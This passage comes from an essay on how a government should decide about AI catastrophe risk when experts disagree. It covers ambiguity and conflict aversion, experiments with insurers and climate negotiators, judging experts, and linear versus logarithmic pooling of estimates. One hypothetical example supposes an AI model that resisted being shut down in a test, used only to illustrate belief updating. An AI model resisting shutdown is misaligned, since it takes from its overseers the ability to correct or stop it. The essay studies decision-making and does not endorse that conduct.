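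They put the conflicting distributions into DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and compared several paths of emission cuts with business as usual. Ambiguity aversion made the cuts more valuable. The effect was small when they assumed damage rises gently with temperature, and very large when they assumed it rises steeply at high temperatures. In the steep case, ambiguity aversion affected the results about as much as a parameter economists have studied far more, which governs both aversion to ordinary risk and the wish to smooth consumption over time.

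This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion can affect a realistic policy decision, but it doesn't apply directly to AI. Millner and colleagues mostly treated economic quantities as known, so their case is closer to the example in which everybody agrees that the rule costs 5. An AI measure could also do least good where the danger is greatest. A country that paused its own AI development might let a less careful developer abroad take the lead, and that would matter most if the worried experts were right.

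Experts sometimes narrow their range instead, which can also push policy in either direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5–4.5°C in its fifth report and 2.5–4°C in its sixth. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, calculated how this change should affect the amount a policymaker would pay to prevent all future climate damage. In their model, very high warming does disproportionate damage, so willingness to pay rises with the average of climate sensitivity squared. That average equals the squared mean plus the variance, so greater uncertainty increases willingness to pay.

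For a policymaker who simply adopts the IPCC's view, the average square falls from about 14.2 to 11.5 between the two reports. The mean rises slightly, from 3.2°C to 3.3°C, but the standard deviation drops from 2°C to 0.8°C, which lowers the average square by more than the higher mean raises it. On these figures, more precise science would make this policymaker willing to pay less.

Freeman and colleagues then considered a policymaker who starts out less worried than the IPCC and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to combine a report with existing beliefs. This policymaker initially expects 2°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 2°C, which gives an average square of 8. Reading the fifth report raises the expected warming to 2.46°C but reduces the uncertainty so much that the average square falls to about 7.6. Reading the sixth report instead raises the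 average square to about 10.1. In their model, the width of the IPCC's range does not affect whether such a reader becomes more willing to act. A narrower range makes the report more persuasive but also reduces the reader's remaining uncertainty, and the two effects cancel exactly. The sixth report makes the reader more willing to act because its range is centred on a higher value.

These results come from assumed probability curves and an imaginary policymaker, and they don't involve ambiguity aversion. The AI example gives a similar result for a different reason. Suppose the two experts came to agree on 7.57%, the minister's original average. The expected loss would be 7.57 from waiting and 8.785 from acting, so a minister using any of the three rules would wait. In the original example, the maxmin minister and the one using the smooth model acted only because the experts disagreed. A government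 that responds to ambiguity in this way may lose interest in regulating once the experts agree, unless they agree on a high enough figure.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Some theorists think a government shouldn't behave like this. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or avoiding information.

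The 90-ball urn shows how someone might come to avoid information. A maxmin player prefers bet D, on black or yellow, to bet C, on red or yellow. Before the player chooses a bet, somebody offers to reveal whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the player has to choose between red and black. Red's chance is then at least 1/3, since there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones, whereas black's chance could be zero. The player will therefore switch to C, which might win on only 30 of the 90 balls, while D wins on exactly 60. A player who foresees this switch would pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

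The argument assumes that the player re-evaluates the bets after hearing the news and can't commit to D in advance. Ministers are often in that position, since they can rarely bind themselves or their successors. A minister who reasons like this player might turn down a free and accurate study of AI risk, which would defeat the main purpose of waiting for better evidence.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that obeying the axioms can be irrational too. The axioms require a person's choices to be consistent but don't require the beliefs behind those choices to make sense. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless and ignores all evidence to the contrary violates none of the axioms.

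Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a government deciding whether to go to war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree about how likely the country is to have a working weapon within a year, and different probabilities would lead to different decisions. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for the government to pick 90% just to have a number and then go to war because of it. They apply the same reasoning to a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine that will save some babies and kill others, in unknown numbers. The official may have to face bereaved parents and could hardly tell them that the decision was based on a made-up probability.

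They describe two common ways for a government to decide under ambiguity. It can keep to a default unless it has good reason to depart from it, or it can compare worst cases. They accept that both have faults, since relying on defaults encourages a bias towards the status quo and comparing worst cases violates the sure-thing principle.

In the war example, the default is obviously peace. For AI, the default could be either no new law or no new technology, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

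Gilboa and colleagues also argue that the sure-thing principle is less compelling in decisions like these than in the 90-ball example, where the player can see afterwards whether the ball was yellow. A president who goes to war never learns what would have happened otherwise. To apply Savage's axioms, the president has to imagine events that combine the results of both choices, and nobody will observe whether those events occurred. A minister who regulates AI has the same difficulty.

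The two sides are closer than they appear. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods, which Savage's approach relies on, don't answer basic questions such as what makes a belief reasonable. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with them that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices, but thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust options rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. He accepts that what counts as robust depends on context, and that robust choices will therefore break some of the usual consistency rules.

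Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism is strongest when a government has to decide repeatedly as evidence comes in, because avoiding information then does damage. Gilboa and colleagues have the better case when the probabilities have no foundation. A minister who can justify the weight of 0.3, perhaps from the experts' past accuracy, has a good reason to average. If the minister made the number up, the decision to wait is as arbitrary as the number, since 0.4 would have led to action.

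### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Both camps assume that the decision maker knows what could happen and is unsure only how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't true of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. They argue that many possible harms from these systems have not happened and that no one has thought of them, so analysts can't assign probabilities to them. By contrast, regulators who assess a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Climate scientists can likewise define and measure temperature and sea level.

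An incomplete list of possible outcomes affects all three rules. A minister who averages will leave out any loss that nobody has imagined. A maxmin minister considers only the worst case on the list, which may not be the real worst case, so maxmin may be less cautious than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

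Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list through a routine process. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost. The agency would publish the story with a revised estimate of the overall risk, then start on another. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

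They expect the process to curb excessive alarm as well as complacency, because underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a specific chain of events instead of reacting to a vague fear. They concede that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty.

Their objection weakens the experts' probabilities more than it weakens the idea of a list. A government can define a broad outcome, such as human extinction, without knowing every way it could happen, and Carpenter and colleagues themselves group possible disasters into categories such as attacks on energy systems and biological weapons. But an expert who gives a broad category a probability of 0.25 has to allow for routes that nobody has thought of, and has no obvious way to estimate how likely they are.

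A rule could also have consequences that nobody has listed, such as pushing dangerous research where no regulator can see it. An agency that wrote only stories about AI disasters would add to the list of bad outcomes from waiting but not to the list of bad outcomes from acting. A maxmin minister who relied on those stories would be more likely to regulate, even if a similar effort to imagine how the rule might fail would have found something worse.

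## Conflicting estimates compared with vague ones

A minister who follows the maxmin rule will make the same decision whether two experts agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25%, or one says 0.1% and the other says 25%. So will a minister who takes midpoints. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people treat the two situations alike. If they don't, experts could change a government's decision by agreeing on a wide range instead of arguing for separate figures, without anyone learning anything new.

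### Smithson's hypothesis

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, proposed that people would rather hear two equally believable sources give the same vague message than hear them contradict each other, even if the two pairs of messages are equally informative. His three studies generally supported this, and his participants judged conflicting sources less credible than vague ones. The participants were students, and Gajdos and Vergnaud point out that they responded to verbal statements, not numerical probabilities.

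Smithson offers two explanations. The first is that listeners, as a rule of thumb, suspect that sources who contradict each other aren't trustworthy. The second is that listeners whose sources conflict have to disagree with at least one of them, on top of putting up with the uncertainty they would face even if the sources agreed.

Participants clearly preferred vague estimates to conflicting ones when the possible outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was likely, or a good one unlikely, they tended to prefer conflicting estimates, possibly because at least one expert on a divided panel then offers definite hope.

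The first explanation does not easily account for this pattern. Participants thought less of conflicting sources whether the outcome was good or bad, but they markedly avoided those sources only when it was good. The pattern also limits what we can infer about AI from these studies, because a catastrophe is a bad outcome, and Smithson found the weakest evidence of conflict aversion for bad outcomes.

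Smithson and colleagues later asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and hiring a pair of experts to spot forgeries. When participants saw a summary of each pair's findings, 65% of the time they chose a pair who agreed but were unsure over a pair who disagreed. When they saw the verdicts painting by painting, they did so 57% of the time. Participants did not clearly expect fewer genuine works when the experts disagreed, so pessimism doesn't seem to explain the preference. But the outcome was again a good one, and no money depended on the answers.

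### How conflict aversion could change a decision

Gajdos and Vergnaud built a model that treats aversion to imprecision and aversion to conflict as separate traits. In its simplest version, the decision maker starts from the midpoint of the experts' estimates and moves some way towards the worse end. Let *m* be the midpoint and *r* the distance from there to either end. For a possible loss, the decision maker acts as if its probability were

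$$p_{\text{vague}} = m + \theta r \quad\text{or}\quad p_{\text{conflict}} = m + \alpha r,$$

depending on whether the experts agree on the range or take opposite ends of it. Here θ measures aversion to imprecision and α aversion to conflict, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision maker fits Smithson's hypothesis if α is larger than θ.

For estimates of 0.1% and 25%, *m* is 12.55% and *r* is 12.45 percentage points. A minister with a θ of 0.3 and an α of 0.6 would treat a range the experts agree on like a known probability of about 16%, and conflicting estimates like a known probability of about 20%. If a measure is worth adopting when the probability is above 18%, this minister will act when the experts disagree and wait when they agree on the range. Swapping the values of θ and α reverses both decisions.

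Aversion to conflict, like aversion to ambiguity, would count against acting if the experts were quarrelling about the measure's cost instead.

### What insurers charged

Insurers are a useful group to test because they deal with unlikely losses for a living, and the premiums they would charge measure their caution. In one survey, 78 French actuaries wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, and higher still when the ambiguity came from disagreement rather than an imprecise forecast. Gajdos and Vergnaud cite the result as confirming Smithson's hypothesis.

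*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar test on 80 insurance professionals in the United States, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Participants imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes and would pay $100,000 for each one severely damaged by a fire, flood or hurricane. Two firms that model disasters had estimated the yearly probability of such damage. In one situation both firms said 1%, in another both said it was between 0.5% and 2%, and in the third one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant saw all three situations, each with a different hazard, and named the lowest yearly premium they would charge per home, excluding administrative costs.

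| One-year premium, all hazards | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, rose by 25% under imprecision and by 30% under conflict. Cabantous and colleagues concluded that insurers are averse to both kinds of ambiguity, but they couldn't confirm that conflict was worse. If insurers treated the two alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time.

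The results also differed by hazard. When estimates conflicted, insurers charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes than when estimates were vague, though neither difference was statistically significant. For house fires they charged 8.3% less, and that difference was barely significant. In twenty-year contracts, the fire premium was 29.4% lower when estimates conflicted.

### Why a higher premium may not show aversion

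The rise in mean premiums is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks, because a higher expected loss could account for most of it. If the probability is 0.5%, the company should expect claims on five of its 1,000 homes in a year, and if it's 2%, on twenty. An insurer who thinks both figures equally likely will expect 12.5 claims, compared with ten when both firms say 1%. The expected loss per home rises from $1,000 to $1,250. An insurer with no aversion to ambiguity, who always charges the same percentage above the expected loss, would therefore raise the premium by 25%. Mean premiums rose by almost exactly that much under imprecision, and by only about five percentage points more under conflict.

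Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% for the unambiguous case because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. An insurer who thinks in ratios might well settle on 1% in all three situations, and for that insurer the whole increase would reflect aversion. But the ordinary average is the better benchmark because it gives the expected number of claims, and people seem to use it more often. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalysed how people in 24 countries had interpreted phrases such as "very likely" in climate reports. Their best estimates were within five percentage points of the midpoint of their own range about three-quarters of the time. This is only loose support, because five points is wider than the insurers' entire range.

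The researchers saw the problem and did a second analysis that subtracted the expected loss from each premium. But they used an expected loss of $1,125 under ambiguity, whereas averaging 0.5% and 2% gives $1,250. Their figures for how much insurers charged above the expected loss are therefore $125 too high under both imprecision and conflict. On their figures, the ordinary mean of this extra charge was $632 under risk, $982 under imprecision and $948 under conflict. Correcting the last two gives $857 and $823.

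Whether the corrected means show aversion to ambiguity depends on how a neutral insurer sets the extra charge. If it is a fixed sum, insurers added about $200 for ambiguity. If it is a percentage of the expected loss, they hardly changed it (63% under risk, 69% under imprecision and 66% under conflict). They did not charge more for conflict than for imprecision under either assumption.

The medians support the original conclusion better. The median insurer charged exactly the expected loss under risk, but $250 above it under imprecision and $675 above it under conflict, even with the corrected figure of $1,250. At least half the insurers given conflicting estimates charged $1,925 or more, close to the $2,000 that the higher estimate alone would justify, so they may simply have believed the firm that gave it.

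However, medians can vary widely in a sample this small, especially when people answer in round numbers, and the researchers' tests compared means. The gap between the medians of $1,500 and $1,925 also varied by hazard. For fire, the median was $1,500 under both kinds of ambiguity. For hurricanes, it was $1,250 under imprecision, which is what a neutral insurer would charge, and $1,925 under conflict. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that insurers want extra money for ambiguity, but only weak evidence that they want more for conflict than for imprecision.

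### Whether disagreement discredits experts

Cabantous and colleagues also tested Smithson's idea that people trust experts less when they conflict. They expected insurers to blame incompetence when firms gave conflicting estimates, and the difficulty of the task when firms agreed on an imprecise estimate. An insurer who doubted the firms might then lean towards the higher estimate and charge more.

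| Hazard | Called both firms competent: both say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% | Mean premium under conflict, compared with imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 79% | 60% | 8.3% lower |
| Flood | 88% | 85% | 76% | 8.5% higher |
| Hurricane | 66% | 80% | 69% | 13.9% higher |

Disagreement damaged the firms' reputations most in the fire scenario, which was also the only one where it lowered the premium. So losing trust in the experts doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. Insurers typically have long records of house fires, and an insurer who distrusted both firms may have relied instead on a general sense that fires are rare and manageable. Similarly, a minister who concludes from a public quarrel that nobody understands AI could return to an earlier belief, perhaps that the danger is exaggerated.

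Insurers attributed disagreement to the difficulty of the problem as well as to incompetence. In the flood scenario, all 29 who saw the firms disagree said the probability was highly difficult to estimate, compared with 8% of those who saw both firms give 1%.

Disagreement may discredit experts less when people do not expect them to agree. For fires, 72% of insurers found it unusual that the two firms disagreed, and only 15% found it unusual that both said exactly 1%. For hurricanes, slightly more found the exact agreement unusual (52%) than the disagreement (46%). AI catastrophe is more like hurricanes in this respect because it has no track record, so AI experts may lose less credibility by disagreeing than experts on house fires would.

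### Evidence that vagueness can be worse

In two experiments, students facing unlikely losses preferred conflicting estimates to vague ones, the opposite of conflict aversion. In the first, 61 engineering students in Paris considered hypothetical gambles in which they might lose €1,000, with two experts estimating the probability of the loss. For each gamble, the researchers worked out the certain loss that a student would find equally bad. This averaged €221 when both experts said the probability was between 0% and 20%, €146 when both said 10%, and €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%.

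The researchers think students gave extra weight to the expert who sounded certain, such as one who put the chance of a loss at 0% rather than 20%. When a loss is likely, the certain expert is the more pessimistic one, and the pattern reversed as this explanation predicts. Students found a dispute between 80% and 100% worse than an agreed range of 80–100%. This contradicts Smithson's finding that people prefer conflict when a bad outcome is likely.

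The second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, only partly supported this explanation. For unlikely losses, participants again found it worse when experts agreed on a vague range than when they disagreed. They treated a range of 0–20% like a known probability of 16%, but treated the disagreement much like a known 10%, with no sign of giving extra weight to the expert who said 0%. When the researchers asked directly how likely the loss was, the answers showed extra weight for the certain expert only when the experts said 80% and 100%. The effect was tiny, with an average answer of 91% instead of 90%.

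If people do give too much weight to estimates that sound certain, a minister would overweight a sceptic who says the chance of an AI catastrophe is practically zero, but not a worried expert who says 25%. Their disagreement would then push the minister further towards waiting than the average of their two estimates justifies.

*Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans and bets on cards to compare the same people's attitudes to vague and conflicting estimates. Participants could take $3 for certain or guess which type of card they would draw from a deck of 100, winning $10 if they were right. The deck held three types, and participants always knew the number of the first type. For the other two, they sometimes knew the exact numbers and sometimes only the combined total. In the conflict condition, two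 sources disagreed about the split. For example, one gave two and four, and the other gave four and two.

On average, participants bet on the two uncertain types 5.4 times in 32 rounds when they knew the numbers, 4.4 times when the sources disagreed, and 8.6 times when they knew only the total. So they avoided conflict but sought ambiguity. Pushkarskaya and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why they sought ambiguity. The chances of winning were mostly low, and earlier studies had found little ambiguity aversion at low odds. The conflicting bets may also have made the vague ones look attractive by comparison.

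People who disliked conflict more than others did not reliably dislike ambiguity more. The correlation was 0.29, which is not statistically significant with only 30 people in the analysis, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.6. In the brain scans, activity in one region tracked the amount of ambiguity and activity in another tracked the amount of conflict, which also suggests that the two attitudes are separate. If they are, we can't predict how ministers will react to disagreeing experts from how those ministers react to Ellsberg's unknown urn.

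### Climate policymakers in Paris

Few of these experiments involved anyone who makes policy. Berger and Bosetti went to the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015 and interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries. Only 43 were negotiators, three of them heads of delegation. The others included 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations and 10 researchers. After some questions about climate forecasts, each participant compared an urn containing 50 red and 50 black balls with three alternatives:

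- The first held 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, as in Ellsberg's experiment.
- For the second, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black.
- The contents of the third were unknown, but one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records.

Participants picked a colour for each urn, then said which urn they would rather bet on, or that they had no preference. A correct bet was worth €50, but only one participant in 50 played for real money. Berger and Bosetti later gave the same choices to 189 university students in Milan, with smaller prizes but a better chance of being paid.

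| Alternative urn | Group | Preferred the known 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | Policymakers | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Unknown mix | Students | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Contradictory experts | Policymakers | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Contradictory experts | Students | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Coin toss | Policymakers | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Coin toss | Students | 17% | 71% | 12% |

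About half the policymakers avoided the urn the experts disagreed about. One in five preferred it, compared with about one in sixteen students. The policymakers were significantly less averse than the students to both the unknown mix and the contradictory experts. Berger and Bosetti can only speculate about why. Two-thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty, the policymakers were a more varied group, and the two groups were paid differently.

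Slightly fewer policymakers avoided the contradictory experts than avoided the unknown mix, so the table doesn't show that they dislike conflict more than vagueness. But they never had to choose directly between those two urns. The experiment also had no urn for which two experts agreed on a range, so it can't separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of unknown odds in general. The two reactions were closely related, since 34 of the 41 policymakers who avoided the experts' urn also avoided the unknown mix, as did 98 of the 118 students who avoided the experts' urn. That is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation in the brain-imaging study, although here both reactions may simply reflect a preference for known odds.

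Berger and Bosetti included the coin toss to find out whether people avoid ambiguity because they can't work out the odds. The chance of winning on the coin-toss urn is exactly one half, so anyone who calculates it should be indifferent between that urn and the 50–50 urn. Among those who weren't indifferent about the unknown mix, 24 of 58 policymakers and 102 of 150 students were indifferent about the coin toss. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion isn't necessarily a mistake and seems to be a genuine preference about unknown probabilities.

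The argument is weaker for the negotiators, the participants most like ministers. Of the 30 negotiators who weren't indifferent about the unknown mix, only seven were indifferent about the coin toss. Among the other participants, 17 of 28 were. Many negotiators may have reacted to any two-stage bet, whether or not anyone knew the odds. If so, a clearer explanation of the odds might have changed some of their choices.

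Berger and Bosetti accept that the bets were very different from the decisions policymakers face at work, and that researchers have little evidence that such choices predict behaviour elsewhere. The stakes were tiny, since a bet with even odds and a one-in-50 chance of being played for real was worth about 50 cents. The bets were also about winning money, and people in Smithson's studies reacted differently when the outcome was bad.

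Participants could also choose which colour to bet on. Someone who trusted one expert slightly more than the other could bet on that expert's colour and expect to win more than half the time, which may explain why some preferred the disputed urn. A minister can't choose which outcome to benefit from, because a catastrophe is bad whoever predicted it.

Participants could also always avoid the dispute by betting on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. A minister deciding about AI has no such option, because neither acting nor waiting has known odds.

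## How much weight to give each expert

A minister who averages two experts' estimates has to decide how much weight to give each expert, and a small change in the weights can change the decision. In the earlier example, raising the worried expert's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 changed the decision from waiting to acting. Ministers need experts because they can't work out for themselves who is right about AI, so they can't set the weights that way.

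Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. All five are harder to use on AI than in the fields his examples come from, which include medicine and law.

### What a minister can check

Policymakers usually can't check the experts' arguments directly, because judging most of the premises takes expertise in the field. Goldman thinks a listener can still learn something from how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better, although quick and polished answers may only show practice at debating. This test doesn't clearly favour either camp on AI. In the 2023 experiment, sceptics and worried participants could each summarise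 the other side's arguments well, so a debate between them would rarely leave either side without a reply.

Credentials don't separate the camps either. Goldman treats credentials as a sign that established experts approve of someone's methods and knowledge. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, yet Bengio's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, 20%, is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. The award is good evidence that both understand learning systems, but little evidence that either can predict what such systems will do to society.

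An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has something to gain, the minister has good reason to trust the other more.

People who warn about AI and people who reassure may both have something to gain. A company may avoid costly rules by playing down the danger, while one that plays it up advertises the power of its models and may welcome a licensing system that smaller rivals can't afford. Safety researchers often depend on funders who take catastrophe seriously. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding, because consulting more members of the field won't reveal them.

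An expert with an interest in the outcome can still be right, so the minister should ask whether the expert would say the same thing whatever the truth was. A lobbyist who would call AI safe in any case gives the minister no information. An executive who admits to a danger provides quite a lot, because the admission could cost the company sales.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A layperson today can't check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Someone whose predictions keep coming true probably knows the subject. *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) also calls this way of judging sources highly effective, as long as people keep track of the claims and the outcomes.

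The minister can learn very little about whose estimate of AI catastrophe is right by keeping track of outcomes. Suppose the minister thinks that the sceptic's 0.1% and the worried expert's 25% are equally likely to be right, that both estimates cover the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, and that the risk is the same every year. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 96% likely if the worried expert is right, and almost certain if the sceptic is. Those ten years would therefore lower the minister's confidence in the worried expert only from 50% to 49%.

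Experts also make predictions that they can test sooner, such as how well models will perform next year. A good record on these shows that an expert understands how fast the technology is moving. But the same expert could still be wrong about whether a very capable system would stay under control.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* responds to such difficulties by arguing that philosophers should give up on Goldman's question. A minister can't give it up so easily, since ignoring both experts or treating them as equals still means choosing how much weight to give each.

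### When agreement adds evidence

The number of experts on each side is the easiest item on Goldman's list to misuse. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even though each follower is as reliable as the guru, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for a first and a second expert asserting it. The minister should multiply the odds on *H* by

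$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction is the second expert's contribution. It is greater than one only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the minister initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. The first expert would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so a warning triples the odds and raises the minister's estimate to 25%. A warning from a second expert who is equally good and fully independent triples the odds again and raises the estimate to 50%. But if the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, that agreement adds no evidence, even though it isn't automatic, and the estimate stays at 25%.

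The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field often take their views from the same few colleagues. His caution seems justified for AI, since outside experts have to rely on the same published tests and many have read the same arguments for and against catastrophe. A minister who counts the signatures on an open letter will therefore overestimate the evidence behind it.

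An expert can add support for a claim without having entirely separate evidence. Goldman points out that a second expert might listen to the first one's reasons, look for flaws the first missed, and end up agreeing. An AI researcher who tried to refute the case for catastrophe and failed gives the minister more reason to believe it than one who repeats it.

### Why a surprising claim lowers trust in its source

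The minister's existing opinion of AI also affects which expert seems reliable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this in 2003, in which a source is either always right or no better than a coin toss. The listener doesn't know which, so on hearing a claim they update their beliefs about both the claim and the source.

Let *h* be the probability that the listener gave the claim beforehand, and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. After the source asserts the claim, these become

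$$h'=\frac{h(1+r)}{2hr+1-r}\quad\text{and}\quad r'=\frac{2hr}{2hr+1-r}.$$

Trust in the source rises if the listener already thought the claim more likely than not, and falls otherwise.

Two hypothetical officials each give every expert a 60% chance of being reliable. A worried expert tells them that AI companies will lose control of a powerful system within 20 years. The first official, who had thought this 20% likely, now thinks it 50% likely, but gives the expert only a 37.5% chance of being reliable. The second, who had thought it 80% likely, now thinks it 94% likely and gives the expert a 71% chance of being reliable.

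Then a sceptical expert, working independently, tells them that no such thing will happen.

| After hearing both experts | Official who started at 20% | Official who started at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing control | 20% | 80% |
| Trust in the worried expert | 15% | 60% |
| Trust in the sceptical expert | 60% | 15% |

The two statements cancel out, so both officials end up with the opinion of AI they began with. But each official now trusts a different expert more, although both had trusted the experts equally and heard the same statements. Average trust has also fallen, because two experts who contradict each other can't both be reliable. This fits Smithson's suggestion that disagreement makes sources less credible.

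The difference in trust also affects how the officials respond to later evidence. Suppose both officials think it 50% likely that a new model resisted being shut down in a test, and the worried expert then reports that it did. The first official's estimate rises to 57.5% and the second's to 80%. More reports from the same expert could therefore leave the officials further apart on a question where they had agreed.

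People seem to judge sources partly by what they say. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each one. In one scenario, either a specialist nurse or a drug addict recommended drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 new participants, expected claims raised the ratings by a similar amount, but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.2 points, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect.

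In companion experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. When the source was unreliable, ratings fell by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in the other. The Bovens and Hartmann model doesn't allow for this drop, because an unreliable source in that model is only uninformative. If officials react the same way to an expert they distrust, a warning from that expert could make them less worried. However, the experiments used sources such as a drug addict giving medical advice, and few officials would rate an AI researcher that low.

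It is reasonable to lose some trust in an expert who says something implausible, but officials who do so risk judging experts by the very opinions of AI that the experts are supposed to inform. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that received ten reports from a source of unknown quality. Agents that adjusted their trust according to whether the reports matched their expectations formed beliefs about as accurate as those of agents that never did. So a minister who sets the weights before the experts give their estimates may lose little accuracy, and would avoid grading experts on whether they agree with the ministry.

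### Averages and logarithmic pools

Even with the weights settled, the minister has to choose a way of combining the estimates. Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation*, describe the weighted average used in the earlier examples, known as the linear opinion pool, as one of the most widely used methods. The main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, if expert *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and gives the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the pooled probability *P* satisfies

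$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Koundouri and colleagues mention external Bayesianity as one reason to prefer logarithmic pooling. Suppose new evidence arrives and the experts agree on how strongly it bears on the question. With logarithmic pooling, the minister gets the same answer whether each expert updates before the estimates are pooled or the minister pools the old estimates and then updates the result. Linear pooling doesn't guarantee this.

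The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters a great deal when estimates are as far apart as those on AI. With equal weights, the linear pool of 0.1% and 25% is 12.55%, while the logarithmic pool is about 1.8%. In the first section's illustrative table, licensing was worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe was above 2.5%, so the minister would adopt it after linear pooling and reject it after logarithmic pooling. To reach that threshold, the expert who estimated 25% would need a weight of about 10% in the linear pool but 56% in the logarithmic one.

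The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive than the linear pool to very low estimates. If the sceptic said one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the linear pool would barely move, but the logarithmic pool would drop from 1.8% to 0.6%. If an expert said exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero, whatever the other experts said. This sensitivity makes sense if the sceptic has worked out the figure carefully. But if "one in a thousand" is just a way of saying "I don't take this seriously", the logarithmic result depends heavily on a number the sceptic didn't mean literally.

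Pooling ranges can hide disagreement, just as taking midpoints does. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, notes that if one expert gives a range of 0–4 and another gives 4–8, averaging the endpoints produces 2–6, the same result as if both had said 2–6. Taking the lowest and highest figures would give 0–8, which keeps the extremes but hides the fact that each expert rejects half the range.

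### Belief and plausibility

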